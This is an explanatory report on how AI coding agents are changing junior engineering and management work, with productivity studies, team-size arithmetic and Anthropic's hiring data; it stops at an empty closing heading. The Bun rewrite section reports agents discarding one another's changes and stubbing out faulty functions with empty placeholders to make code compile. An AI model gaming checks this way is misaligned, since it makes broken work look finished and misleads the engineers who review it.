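# AI agents in software work: the loss of junior engineering and middle-management jobs, and the training of future engineers

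## How software teams hire, train and manage engineers

AI agents are systems that use tools such as code editors and test runners to carry out multi-step tasks with little direction along the way. Software companies now give them much of the coding, testing and bug-fixing that once went to junior engineers, along with some of the reporting and coordination that occupied middle managers. Both groups could lose work. Today's senior engineers learned their trade on the junior tasks that agents are now given, so a company that stops giving those tasks to beginners may later have too few people able to run its systems.

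### The team before agents

Writing code is one part of software delivery, the process of turning a request for a change into working software for users. Someone specifies the change, writes the code, tests it, asks a colleague to review it, releases it, and repairs it when it breaks. A small team usually did all this. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (Ju, Sajnani and colleagues, 2021) describes such a team at Microsoft as one engineering manager and several developers, with no smaller teams inside it.

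A junior engineer is in the first few years of work and usually does well-defined tasks under supervision. A senior engineer decides what to build, judges other people's work and handles failures alone. Companies build this difference into their job grades. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, describes its grades in *Organizational Structure*, part of its public handbook. The lowest grade covers a person's own work, the next covers work within the team, and the senior grade covers work across functions. Labour researchers can rarely observe workers' responsibilities or supervision directly, so they often count workers aged 22 to 25, or people with certain job titles, as juniors.

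In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Russinovich and Hanselman put the usual ratio of early-career developers to technical leads at roughly ten to one. This rough estimate leaves out senior engineers who aren't leads. Job titles suggest a smaller gap between the number of junior and senior engineers. Ju and colleagues invited 1,629 Microsoft developers who had recently joined a team to take a survey, and 60% of them had junior titles while 40% had senior ones. Developers new to a team are probably more junior than the workforce as a whole.

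Engineers spent only a small part of their week writing code. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States in mid-2024. Communication and meetings took about 12% of their time, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. The rest went to eleven other activities, including writing tests, documentation, security work and customers' support tickets. The exact shares are uncertain because only 8% of the developers invited gave complete answers and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites an older figure of 6.4 hours a week for code review, which is 16% of a 40-hour week and about three times the Microsoft share. But Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, also concluded from 5,971 responses that developers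 spend little time on development itself. A tool that only wrote new code would have affected perhaps a ninth of the 2024 week, whereas agents matter more for jobs because they also debug, test and document.

Engineering managers plan and negotiate, assign tasks, evaluate people, and settle conflicts within the team and with other teams, according to Ju and colleagues. Some companies separate technical authority from this job. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) describes a "tech lead", usually an engineer, who has the final say on a project's technical decisions, while the manager picks that lead, coaches the team, appraises performance and helps with pay and hiring. Agile teams, which plan in short cycles and aim to manage themselves, still have engineering managers. *Why Does the Engineering Manager Still Exist in Agile Software Development?* (2025) attributes this to managers' formal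 responsibility for people's careers and to their technical knowledge, which makes them the best link between the team and the rest of the organisation.

More senior managers oversaw the engineering managers. In the job descriptions in GitLab's *Engineering Leadership*, a senior manager runs up to six teams, meets regularly with their managers and improves processes shared between teams. A director makes long-term technical plans, coordinates projects across several teams and reports progress in business terms. Middle managers are all the managers between the executives and the people who do the work. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* calls them "bosses who have bosses". In software they are mainly engineering managers, directors and programme managers, who run projects or processes.

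The number of managers a company needs depends on the span of control, which is the number of people who report directly to one manager. At Google, 8 to 12 was most common, within a range of 3 to 30. GitLab aims for about seven and accepts 4 to 10, because with fewer reports the drawbacks of an extra layer of management outweigh the benefits, and with more the manager has no time for proper one-to-one meetings. Small increases in span remove many management posts. For example, 48 engineers need seven managers if each manager has up to seven reports, but only four if each has twelve.

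### Junior tasks as training

Begel and Simon, in *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, watched eight recent graduates at Microsoft for 85 hours during their first six months. According to *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), a blog account of a talk by Begel, the new developers read far more code than they wrote. When they worked on bugs, they mostly reproduced, reported and sorted them, and did much less debugging. They also ran tests, searched documentation and asked a lot of questions, so most of their work was not programming in the popular sense. Their difficulties came mainly from poor communication, and much less from weak technical skills.

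Managers gave new engineers small tasks first. *Please Turn Your Cameras On* (2020), a study of remote hiring during the pandemic, recommends an early task as small as correcting a spelling error. One manager interviewed by Ju and colleagues gave newcomers simple bugs or configuration settings in the first week, then small bugs and simple features for two or three weeks. They spent the next three to nine months on further bugs and features in one part of the system before they designed a feature. Another manager expected newcomers to work independently by six months. In a survey of Microsoft managers, 86% said they started junior engineers on simple tasks and moved them to complex ones, and 49% said they did this with senior engineers. Only 37 managers replied, but 12 of the 15 interviewed described the same practice.

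Fixing a spelling mistake takes a beginner through nearly the whole of software delivery at very low risk, though the fix itself is worth almost nothing to the company. The beginner has to find the right file, build the program, run the tests, get a colleague's approval and see the change released. Of 61 tasks that newcomers described to Ju and colleagues, 41 led to learning. Russinovich and Hanselman make the same point about simple bug fixes, through which juniors learned a project's standards, its architecture and the systems that build and test it.

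Part of what juniors picked up was codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught from text, such as the syntax of a language or the steps of a release. The rest was tacit knowledge, which comes only through practice, such as a sense of which part of an old system will break when someone changes it. Juniors depended on working near people who had this tacit knowledge. Nearly all the developers interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) had had a mentor, and one of them called mentoring the most important help a newcomer can get. Yet in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, mentoring and onboarding were among the activities that took the least time. Most of the teaching probably happened during ordinary work, in code reviews and answers to questions, which timesheets would not record as teaching.

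Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, describe these tasks as the early stages of an apprenticeship. They interviewed eight students and recent graduates and six senior engineers in South Korea. One of the seniors, a startup founder, recalled starting as a part-time developer who wrote code as told, debugged every day and tested whatever came back. He credited that drudgery with his later growth. The talent pipeline, the sequence of hiring, supervised work and promotion that turns beginners into senior engineers, was largely a by-product of companies needing small jobs done.

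### Hiring, leaving and dismissal

A company can shrink its junior ranks without dismissing anyone. Take an invented firm of 100 engineers, 60 junior and 40 senior. Each year six juniors leave for other jobs, six win promotion, and six seniors leave or retire. The firm hires twelve new juniors and stays exactly as it was. Its hiring rate, the share of the workforce that joins in a given period, is 12% a year, and its separation rate, the share that leaves, is also 12%. (A promotion is not a separation, since the person stays.)

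Suppose the firm now stops all hiring, including of senior engineers, while the same proportions of its staff continue to leave and be promoted.

| | Juniors | Seniors | Dismissals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| After 1 year | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| After 3 years | 31 | 37 | 0 |
| After 5 years | 20 | 32 | 0 |

In the first year, the firm loses a fifth of its juniors, while the number of seniors stays the same. The number of seniors falls later because fewer juniors remain to promote.

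News reports often conflate the number employed, the hiring rate and dismissals, but here the three changed differently. After a year, the number employed has fallen by 12% and the hiring rate has dropped from 12% to zero, while dismissals have not risen. A firm that dismissed twelve juniors while hiring as usual would end the year at the same size as one that froze hiring, but the dismissals would harm its own staff, whereas a freeze harms graduates outside the firm. Hiring can also drop without any loss of jobs, when fewer people quit and fewer places need filling. Displacement here means the loss of work to a machine, either through dismissal or because a job is never filled, so a freeze counts only if the machine is the reason for it.

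Most people who leave American jobs do so by choice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) reported 5.1 million separations in August 2026, including 3.1 million quits and 1.6 million layoffs and discharges. Employers can therefore cut many jobs without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Nich Tremper, an economist at the payroll company Gusto, told Axios that small firms often do this with managers, leaving a departing manager's post empty and expanding the job of one who stays.

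Job openings can rise while hiring falls. US openings rose in October 2026, and Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services, two fields vulnerable to AI, led the increase. Hires fell by 104,000 that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), and the monthly hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

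### From junior tasks to a shortage of seniors

The argument that agents endanger the profession joins four steps:

1. Agents do the tasks that companies used to give to juniors.
2. Companies then hire fewer juniors, and with smaller teams they need fewer managers.
3. Fewer people gain the experience that makes a senior engineer.
4. Some years later, senior engineers run short.

Russinovich and Hanselman describe most of this chain but don't discuss managers. They argue that agents speed up engineers who can already judge the output and slow down those who can't, which gives companies a reason to "hire seniors, automate juniors". When a technology lowers a firm's demand for junior workers relative to senior ones, economists call it seniority-biased technological change. Payroll studies have measured a decline in the hiring of young developers, but the shortage of senior engineers is still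 a prediction.

Any one of these steps may not happen even if the others do. Companies might give junior tasks to agents and still hire juniors, because cheaper software brings in more orders or because they want seniors later. One senior engineer at a large Korean enterprise told Yu and Moon that juniors there did and learned much the same as before, except that they now had AI available. None of the other five seniors reported this, and Yu and Moon tentatively suggest that formal training programmes in large firms protect junior work. Hiring can also fall for reasons unrelated to agents, such as high interest rates or the end of a boom, in which case AI would not have caused any shortage that followed.

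Companies may find managers harder to cut than junior engineers, since teams still need coaching and appraisal when code takes less work to produce. Beginners might acquire judgement in a new way, perhaps by directing agents from their first day. A smaller supply of senior engineers is a shortage only if companies still want as many of them. If agents come to do senior work as well, the supply of new senior engineers could end without employers noticing a gap, which would change the profession much more than a shortage would.

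### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, brought the question to a wide public in May 2025. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He listed technology, finance, law and consulting among the exposed fields. The article suggested that employers might first stop opening new jobs, then stop filling the ones that people left, and only then replace workers with agents, so hiring would fall well before dismissals rose.

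Amodei offered no calculation for either number. He also had a product to sell, and had spent the same day on stage promoting its ability to write code. When critics accused him of hype, he answered that they should ask themselves what would happen if he was right. The forecast extends to May 2030 at the latest, so nobody can fully assess it yet.

Amodei's account has changed since, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was stressing that when a machine does 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the remaining 10% and produce about ten times as much. He invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that making a resource cheaper to use can raise total use of it. In June he was gloomier again, and said that large and lasting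 job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June. He compared occupations by their exposure to AI, measured as the share of their tasks that people already use AI to do. Unemployment had not worsened in the more exposed occupations relative to the others. This is evidence against a general replacement of workers so far, but it is weaker evidence about beginners, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job and so assign no occupation to graduates still looking for their first. McCrory also reported that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had softened over the past year.

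## What agents do in software delivery, and what that does to team size

In 2026 AI agents work on every step of software delivery, from drafting a specification to fixing faults after release, but they speed up some steps much more than others. The number of engineers a company needs depends on how much the slower steps delay the faster ones, and on how much more software people want once it becomes cheaper to make.

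Most of the evidence comes from records that developers leave as they work. A commit is a saved set of related changes to the code. Developers open a pull request to have colleagues review finished changes and merge them into the project's main version. A release is that version packaged for users.

### Two rewrites in 2026

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time for 11 days in May. They replaced 535,496 lines of code, and the AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works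 for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the result. He also used a model that Anthropic had not yet released, which gave him better tools than most engineers had at the time.

GitHub's rewrite took longer and involved more people. The company, which hosts software projects, moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026) wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). The AI use cost about $120,000. GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", but Jovanović (2026) wrote in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub led the work but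 teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed the code.

Neither bill includes staff pay. Both projects also suited agents unusually well, because the old program already defined what the new one should do and the existing tests could check whether it did.

### From request to working code

A change request usually starts in an issue tracker, where developers discuss what it requires before one of them takes it on. Agents can draft and criticise a specification, but in both rewrites a person chose the goal. Sumner was tired of fixing the same sorts of crash one by one. He himself decided to convert the whole program at once and to keep the new code close enough to the old that his team could still maintain it.

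He then spent about three hours with Claude deciding how patterns in the old language should map to the new one, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and two more checked each answer. Sumner read the guide and tried it on three files before he had agents work on all 1,448. A mistake in the guide could have spread through the whole program, so checking it was a good use of human time. Little work piled up at this step because the old program had settled most questions. A team building something new has no old program to follow and must find out what its users want.

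Agents have changed coding more than any other part of software delivery. At their peak, Sumner's agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, none of which worked at first. Toub divided one part of GitHub's rewrite among 15 agent sessions, each with its own copy of the code. Agents also write much of the code in everyday work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at one mid-sized software company were labelled as AI-authored.

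Sumner's job at this step was to correct the process. Within two minutes of starting the full run, his agents were running commands that hid or discarded one another's changes, so he banned those commands. Later, when he told agents to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He then told the agents that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He wrote little code, but he needed a senior engineer's judgement to recognise bad workarounds.

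Testing went quickly because Bun already had tests that made more than a million checks on each of three operating systems. Agents first fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling. Two days after the first run on the company's shared test system, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner checked that the tests were actually running and that agents had not skipped any to make them pass. Most delays in testing came from the computers. One slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times. For a new product, someone would first have to decide what the tests should accept as correct.

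### Review

Most of the waiting now happens at review. In the Bun rewrite, two agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One caught a bug that would have freed the same memory twice, in code that had compiled cleanly. Sumner then checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the old and new code, and read a lot of the code himself. But the rewrite added over a million lines, too many for him to read in full. Jovanović points out that no human read all of GitHub's new code either.

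He and colleagues measured what happens when this volume of code reaches an ordinary engineering department. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at their company, an unnamed seller of customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

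Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. AI may have caused part of that too, for example through automated reviewers, so they put the full effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

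Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily. Under two stricter methods, the estimated increase in output from starting to use AI was only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Both estimates are probably too low, because these methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

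The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have done much of the work-splitting that a public target also encourages. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gains were similar across engineering grades but differed greatly by the age of the code. Developers produced 44% more in projects created since 2022 and 12% more in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. Companies that mainly maintain old systems will therefore probably gain less than this one, which also put no limit on spending for AI tools.

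The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times over the same period, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by handing review to machines:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

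AI-authored changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge than other changes of the same size.

Quality did not visibly decline. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers stress that these measures are coarse. They rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline, and they miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain over the years.

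Public projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap vanished when the analysis weighted results by contributor rather than by pull request, so a minority of prolific users may account for it. For contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", a term that suggests people running many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so these people were already getting less review than others.

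### Release and repair

Sumner merged the new version of Bun on 14 May 2026 but did not yet trust it enough to release it. Anthropic started using it in its own coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June, and the programmer Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. He also noted on 19 July that Bun's latest standard release still predated the merge. The agents had written and tested the new code in 11 days, but more than nine weeks after the merge it was still available only as a preview. Agents can do the mechanical work of a release, but someone has to decide when the risk to users is acceptable, and in this case that decision took much longer than the coding.

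GitHub took less risk at each step. Its engineers replaced the old software piece by piece in 128 pull requests while the company kept shipping releases, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). In October the fastest way of running the new version was still optional.

Bun's tests missed some faults that then reached users. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that had worked and then broke. In one case, Rust dropped a necessary instruction from the finished product but kept it in the version developers use for testing, so the fault appeared only in the finished product. In another, an agent had left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit some real projects exceeded.

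The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Agents now do much of the routine repair. An automated tool feeds unusual input to parts of Bun around the clock, and when something breaks, Claude reproduces the fault and proposes a fix. A person reviews each fix, so some of the time saved on repair is spent on additional review.

### The bottleneck formula

The time spent on other steps limits how much faster coding can speed up delivery. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time needed to deliver a change, and agents make it five times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, while coding shrinks to 0.4/5, or 8%, of the old total. Delivery then takes 68% of the old time, which makes it about 1.47 times as fast. Even if coding became instant, delivery would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

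The overall gain from faster coding depends heavily on the share of time that coding takes. Kumar and colleagues found that share to be 11% at Microsoft, where making coding five times faster would speed up the week's work by only about 10%.

The formula also assumes that the other steps take no longer than before, which may not hold because the load on reviewers has doubled. For example, coding might take 40% of the time and review 10%. If coding becomes five times faster but review takes twice as long, the total falls to 78% of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.28. A company in this position would gain more from an extra reviewer than from a faster coding agent.

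Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for such bottlenecks among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that finish a task on their own. Each developer who took up a tool was matched with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The combined effect of all these tools shrinks steadily on the way from code to product:

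| Measure | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since agents can write many of them for a small feature. Counting releases may understate the work, because one release may now contain more than it used to.

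The economists used this pattern to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one step and human effort at the next. This elasticity measures how easily more code can make up for less human work. At zero, extra code would achieve nothing without extra human work, while at one or above, enough code could raise output without limit. If code and human effort carry equal weight in the economists' type of model, an elasticity of 0.25 means that doubling the code with the same human effort would raise the next step's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

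Demand for the finished product may be another bottleneck. The economists also tracked Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on all of them except SourceForge, where it changed little. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies build for their own use, which many engineers work on.

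### How many engineers

A team that becomes twice as productive could halve its staff, or keep everyone and build twice as much. Which happens across the industry depends on demand for software.

Suppose each engineer produces *g* times as much as before. If engineers' pay is the only cost, and companies pass the whole saving on to customers, the price of software falls to 1/*g* of its old level. How much sales rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* stays constant, sales rise by a factor of *g*^*e*. Each engineer produces *g* times as much, so the number of engineers needed changes by a factor of *g*^*e*/*g*, or *g*^(*e* − 1).

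The first two rows of this table use the gain in releases measured by Demirer and colleagues and the main estimate by He and colleagues. The last row uses a doubling.

| Output per engineer (*g*) | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 1.46 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |

If productivity doubles, an industry of 100 engineers shrinks to 71, stays the same or grows to 141, depending on the elasticity. A larger productivity gain makes the change larger but doesn't determine whether the industry grows or shrinks. Amodei had an elasticity above 1 in mind when he invoked the Jevons paradox.

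The formula's assumptions are strong. If companies kept the whole saving as profit instead of cutting prices, customers would buy no more than before, and doubling output per engineer would halve the number of engineers. Agents also cost money. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold in nine months, to $856 per developer a month in April 2026. That is about $10,000 a year, which is still small next to a developer's pay. The formula also ignores changes in pay and the time customers take to respond to lower prices. It treats all engineers as interchangeable, although demand for juniors could fall while demand for seniors rises.

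Nobody knows the elasticity for software as a whole, and the evidence is mixed. The two rewrites suggest that it is high for some kinds of work. Sumner writes that his team would never have spent a year on the project and would have kept fixing bugs instead. Toub also thought a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. Lower costs created the demand for both projects, so the dozens of agents involved did not replace a team that would otherwise have done the work. The app stores suggest a lower elasticity for consumer software, where the number of apps has grown but use has not. This is weak evidence about price, though, because many apps were already free and people have limited time to use them.

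### Job listings and team size

Listings for software jobs reportedly rose by about 15% in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand for engineers, but it can't confirm growth in the number of people employed, which is what the formula concerns. Listings can increase because companies want more staff, because people leave more often, or because employers take longer to hire.

A count of listings also misses changes in the work they describe. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed 9.4 million US job listings in all occupations from January 2021 to June 2025. It measured each listing's exposure, meaning how many of its tasks generative AI could greatly speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, average exposure declined. About 52% of the decline came from employers advertising different jobs, and 39% from changes in the tasks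 within similar jobs. A company can therefore advertise as many engineering jobs as before but expect different work from the people it hires. The data don't isolate software jobs, and they end before the most capable agents arrived.

Teams can shrink without any engineers losing their jobs. For example, 100 engineers might work in ten teams of ten. If each project then needs half as many people and demand for projects doubles, the same 100 engineers could work in twenty teams of five.

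Stories of tiny teams are common, but they usually come from companies with something to sell. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers who used the company's Codex agent to merge about 1,500 pull requests and build up roughly a million lines of code in five months. That is about 100 pull requests a month for each engineer, more than twice the average at the company that He and colleagues studied. The team started with an empty project and agents wrote even the first files, so nobody had to work around old code. The example shows what three people can do under good conditions, but not how many engineers OpenAI would have assigned without agents, or whether it would have taken on the project at all.

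Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues set out to measure team size, but the figures from the customer-support company allow a rough inference about it. The company's pull requests rose 3.1 times while pull requests per active developer rose 2.09 times, so the number of people writing code must have grown by nearly half. Some may have been existing staff, such as managers, who had rarely written code before. The company may also have been growing for reasons unrelated to AI, or taking customers from rivals that then employed fewer engineers. Even so, the figures show no sign that its engineering workforce shrank as output per developer doubled.

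## What happened to hiring at Anthropic

The customer-support company's records cover code and show little about whom it hired. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) measured both agent use and hiring at Anthropic. They work for Anthropic and suggest that the company could be an early indicator for other employers because it has rebuilt its work around AI so thoroughly.

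According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a detailed account from Tencent's technology news service, Anthropic's study used personnel records, logs of agent activity, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards for job applicants. It also included long interviews with 17 employees. Few outside researchers get such records. But the study covers only one company and doesn't compare it with a similar firm without agents.

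### Agent hours and output

In March 2026, agents at Anthropic worked more hours in total than its employees for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed themselves worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research department the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. These totals count simultaneous agents separately, so three agents working for an hour count as three hours. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) points out that six times the hours does not mean six times the output.

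Output per person rose. Engineers' commits reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to The State of AI. Neither figure measures the value of the work. Demirer and colleagues found that a large rise in commits can come with a much smaller rise in releases. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that their productivity had risen by only 50%.

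To separate the effect of agents from the company's rapid growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers before and after they started using coding agents with 74 who had not yet started, the same kind of comparison He and colleagues made. Output showed a sharp and statistically significant rise after engineers started using agents. Wilmers and colleagues concede that engineers did not start at random times. Someone about to begin a large coding project has a good reason to start using an agent that month, and some of the project's code would then be counted as an effect of the agent.

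They also checked quality by comparing code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed both kinds at about the same rate within 90 days. They accept that more code isn't necessarily better or good for the business, but they found no sign that quality had declined. However, the test depends on people noticing faults, and Anthropic's engineers can read only a small part of what their agents produce.

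### Engineers as managers of agents

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer a question, check a result or give the next instruction. By the bottleneck formula, if people took as long to reply as before, even an infinitely fast agent would finish a session only 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8). Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents can produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that they don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, since an idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer.

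The reading load shows how scarce attention has become. The researchers estimated how long an employee would need to read everything that his or her agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
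| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The last figure comes to about 6.4 million words per person. Engineers don't need to read all of it, since much of an agent's output is probably intermediate work that matters only if something goes wrong. But someone has to decide which parts to read, which takes judgement about where mistakes are likely and how much harm they would do.

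Employees responded by putting more of their effort into "meta-work" (the study's term for writing instructions for groups of agents, building tools to monitor them, and setting agents to review one another). Its share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. These percentages are shares of sessions, not of working time. One engineer set up an agent to sort requests from other agents. Another held a performance review for a team of agents and discussed what had gone wrong in their communication.

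Hochstein describes this as engineers becoming managers while remaining engineers. Their work resembles a manager's in that they assign tasks, set priorities and check results. Agents don't need career advice or pay reviews, but they are poor at telling their manager what is urgent. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box in the same tone as they would for a bleeding finger. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an employee with a similar complaint.

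In an April 2026 staff survey, only 20% of respondents said their work had shifted from doing tasks themselves to managing several copies of Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to calendar data. Part of this increase comes from the company's growth and its hiring of more non-technical staff, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical employees who manage no one. Wilmers and colleagues think engineers now spend more time on strategy, which people have to settle by talking to one another. Employees also repeatedly said they needed to meet in person to build trust and hold one another accountable.

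### Fewer juniors among new hires

Between early 2025 and 2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff. The company's advertisements for junior technical jobs dropped especially sharply after December 2025.

In January 2026, managers in the core technical departments began to discuss needing fewer juniors. Teams that used Claude heavily had found that it could do routine coding and debugging. Hiring changed most abruptly for performance engineers, who make software run faster. One interviewee said that Claude's help with this work "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". By April, engineering and research teams were systematically giving less weight to junior grades in hiring. In a survey that month, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired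 fewer people because of AI. Since the company was growing fast, they presumably meant fewer than they would otherwise have hired.

The researchers used software to classify interviewers' comments on thousands of scorecards going back to 2024. The share of assessments that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% for technical jobs, and from 7% to 28% for other jobs. For technical applicants, interviewers also paid more attention to autonomy and judgement and less to expertise in a particular field. Hochstein infers that Anthropic turned away from juniors because it wanted people who could work without close direction, now that agents could do the usual junior tasks, rather than because juniors knew less about a subject.

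Anthropic also has 17 engineers for each product manager, the person who decides what a product should do, and the ratio has been rising. Hochstein had expected it to fall, since faster coding should leave a company short of people to decide what to build. Engineers may be making more of those decisions themselves, which would fit the new emphasis on judgement. Because Anthropic sells tools for programmers, its engineers often know what customers want.

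Technical staff as a whole fell from 61% to 56% of employees. Anthropic attributes this partly to the ordinary growth of its business departments and partly to coding tools that let other staff build their own software. One salesperson made a working data dashboard in three or four hours. Some employees changed jobs within the company as agents took over their tasks. A team that had written short texts for Claude's website, such as greetings, started using AI to write them and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Among employees with at least a year at the company, the monthly rate of moves between departments was 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

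### Shares and numbers

Anthropic tripled in size over the year before the study, so a smaller share of juniors can still be a larger number of people. A rough calculation starts with 100 employees and applies the published shares:

| | Before | After tripling |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 100 | 300 |
| Technical staff | 61 | 168 |
| Junior technical staff | 13 | 24 |

The number of juniors nearly doubles, but it would have reached about 35 if they had remained 21% of technical staff. Because of the shift, there are roughly 11 fewer junior jobs for every 100 people the company started with. The calculation is approximate because the shares go back to early 2025, and the company may have more than tripled since then.

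The number of juniors joining each month is harder to infer. Their share of technical hires fell to a third of its earlier level, so if total technical hiring tripled, Anthropic took on as many juniors as before, and if it only doubled, it took on a third fewer. In either case, juniors missed out on most of a large expansion rather than losing jobs they already had.

### Reasons other than agents

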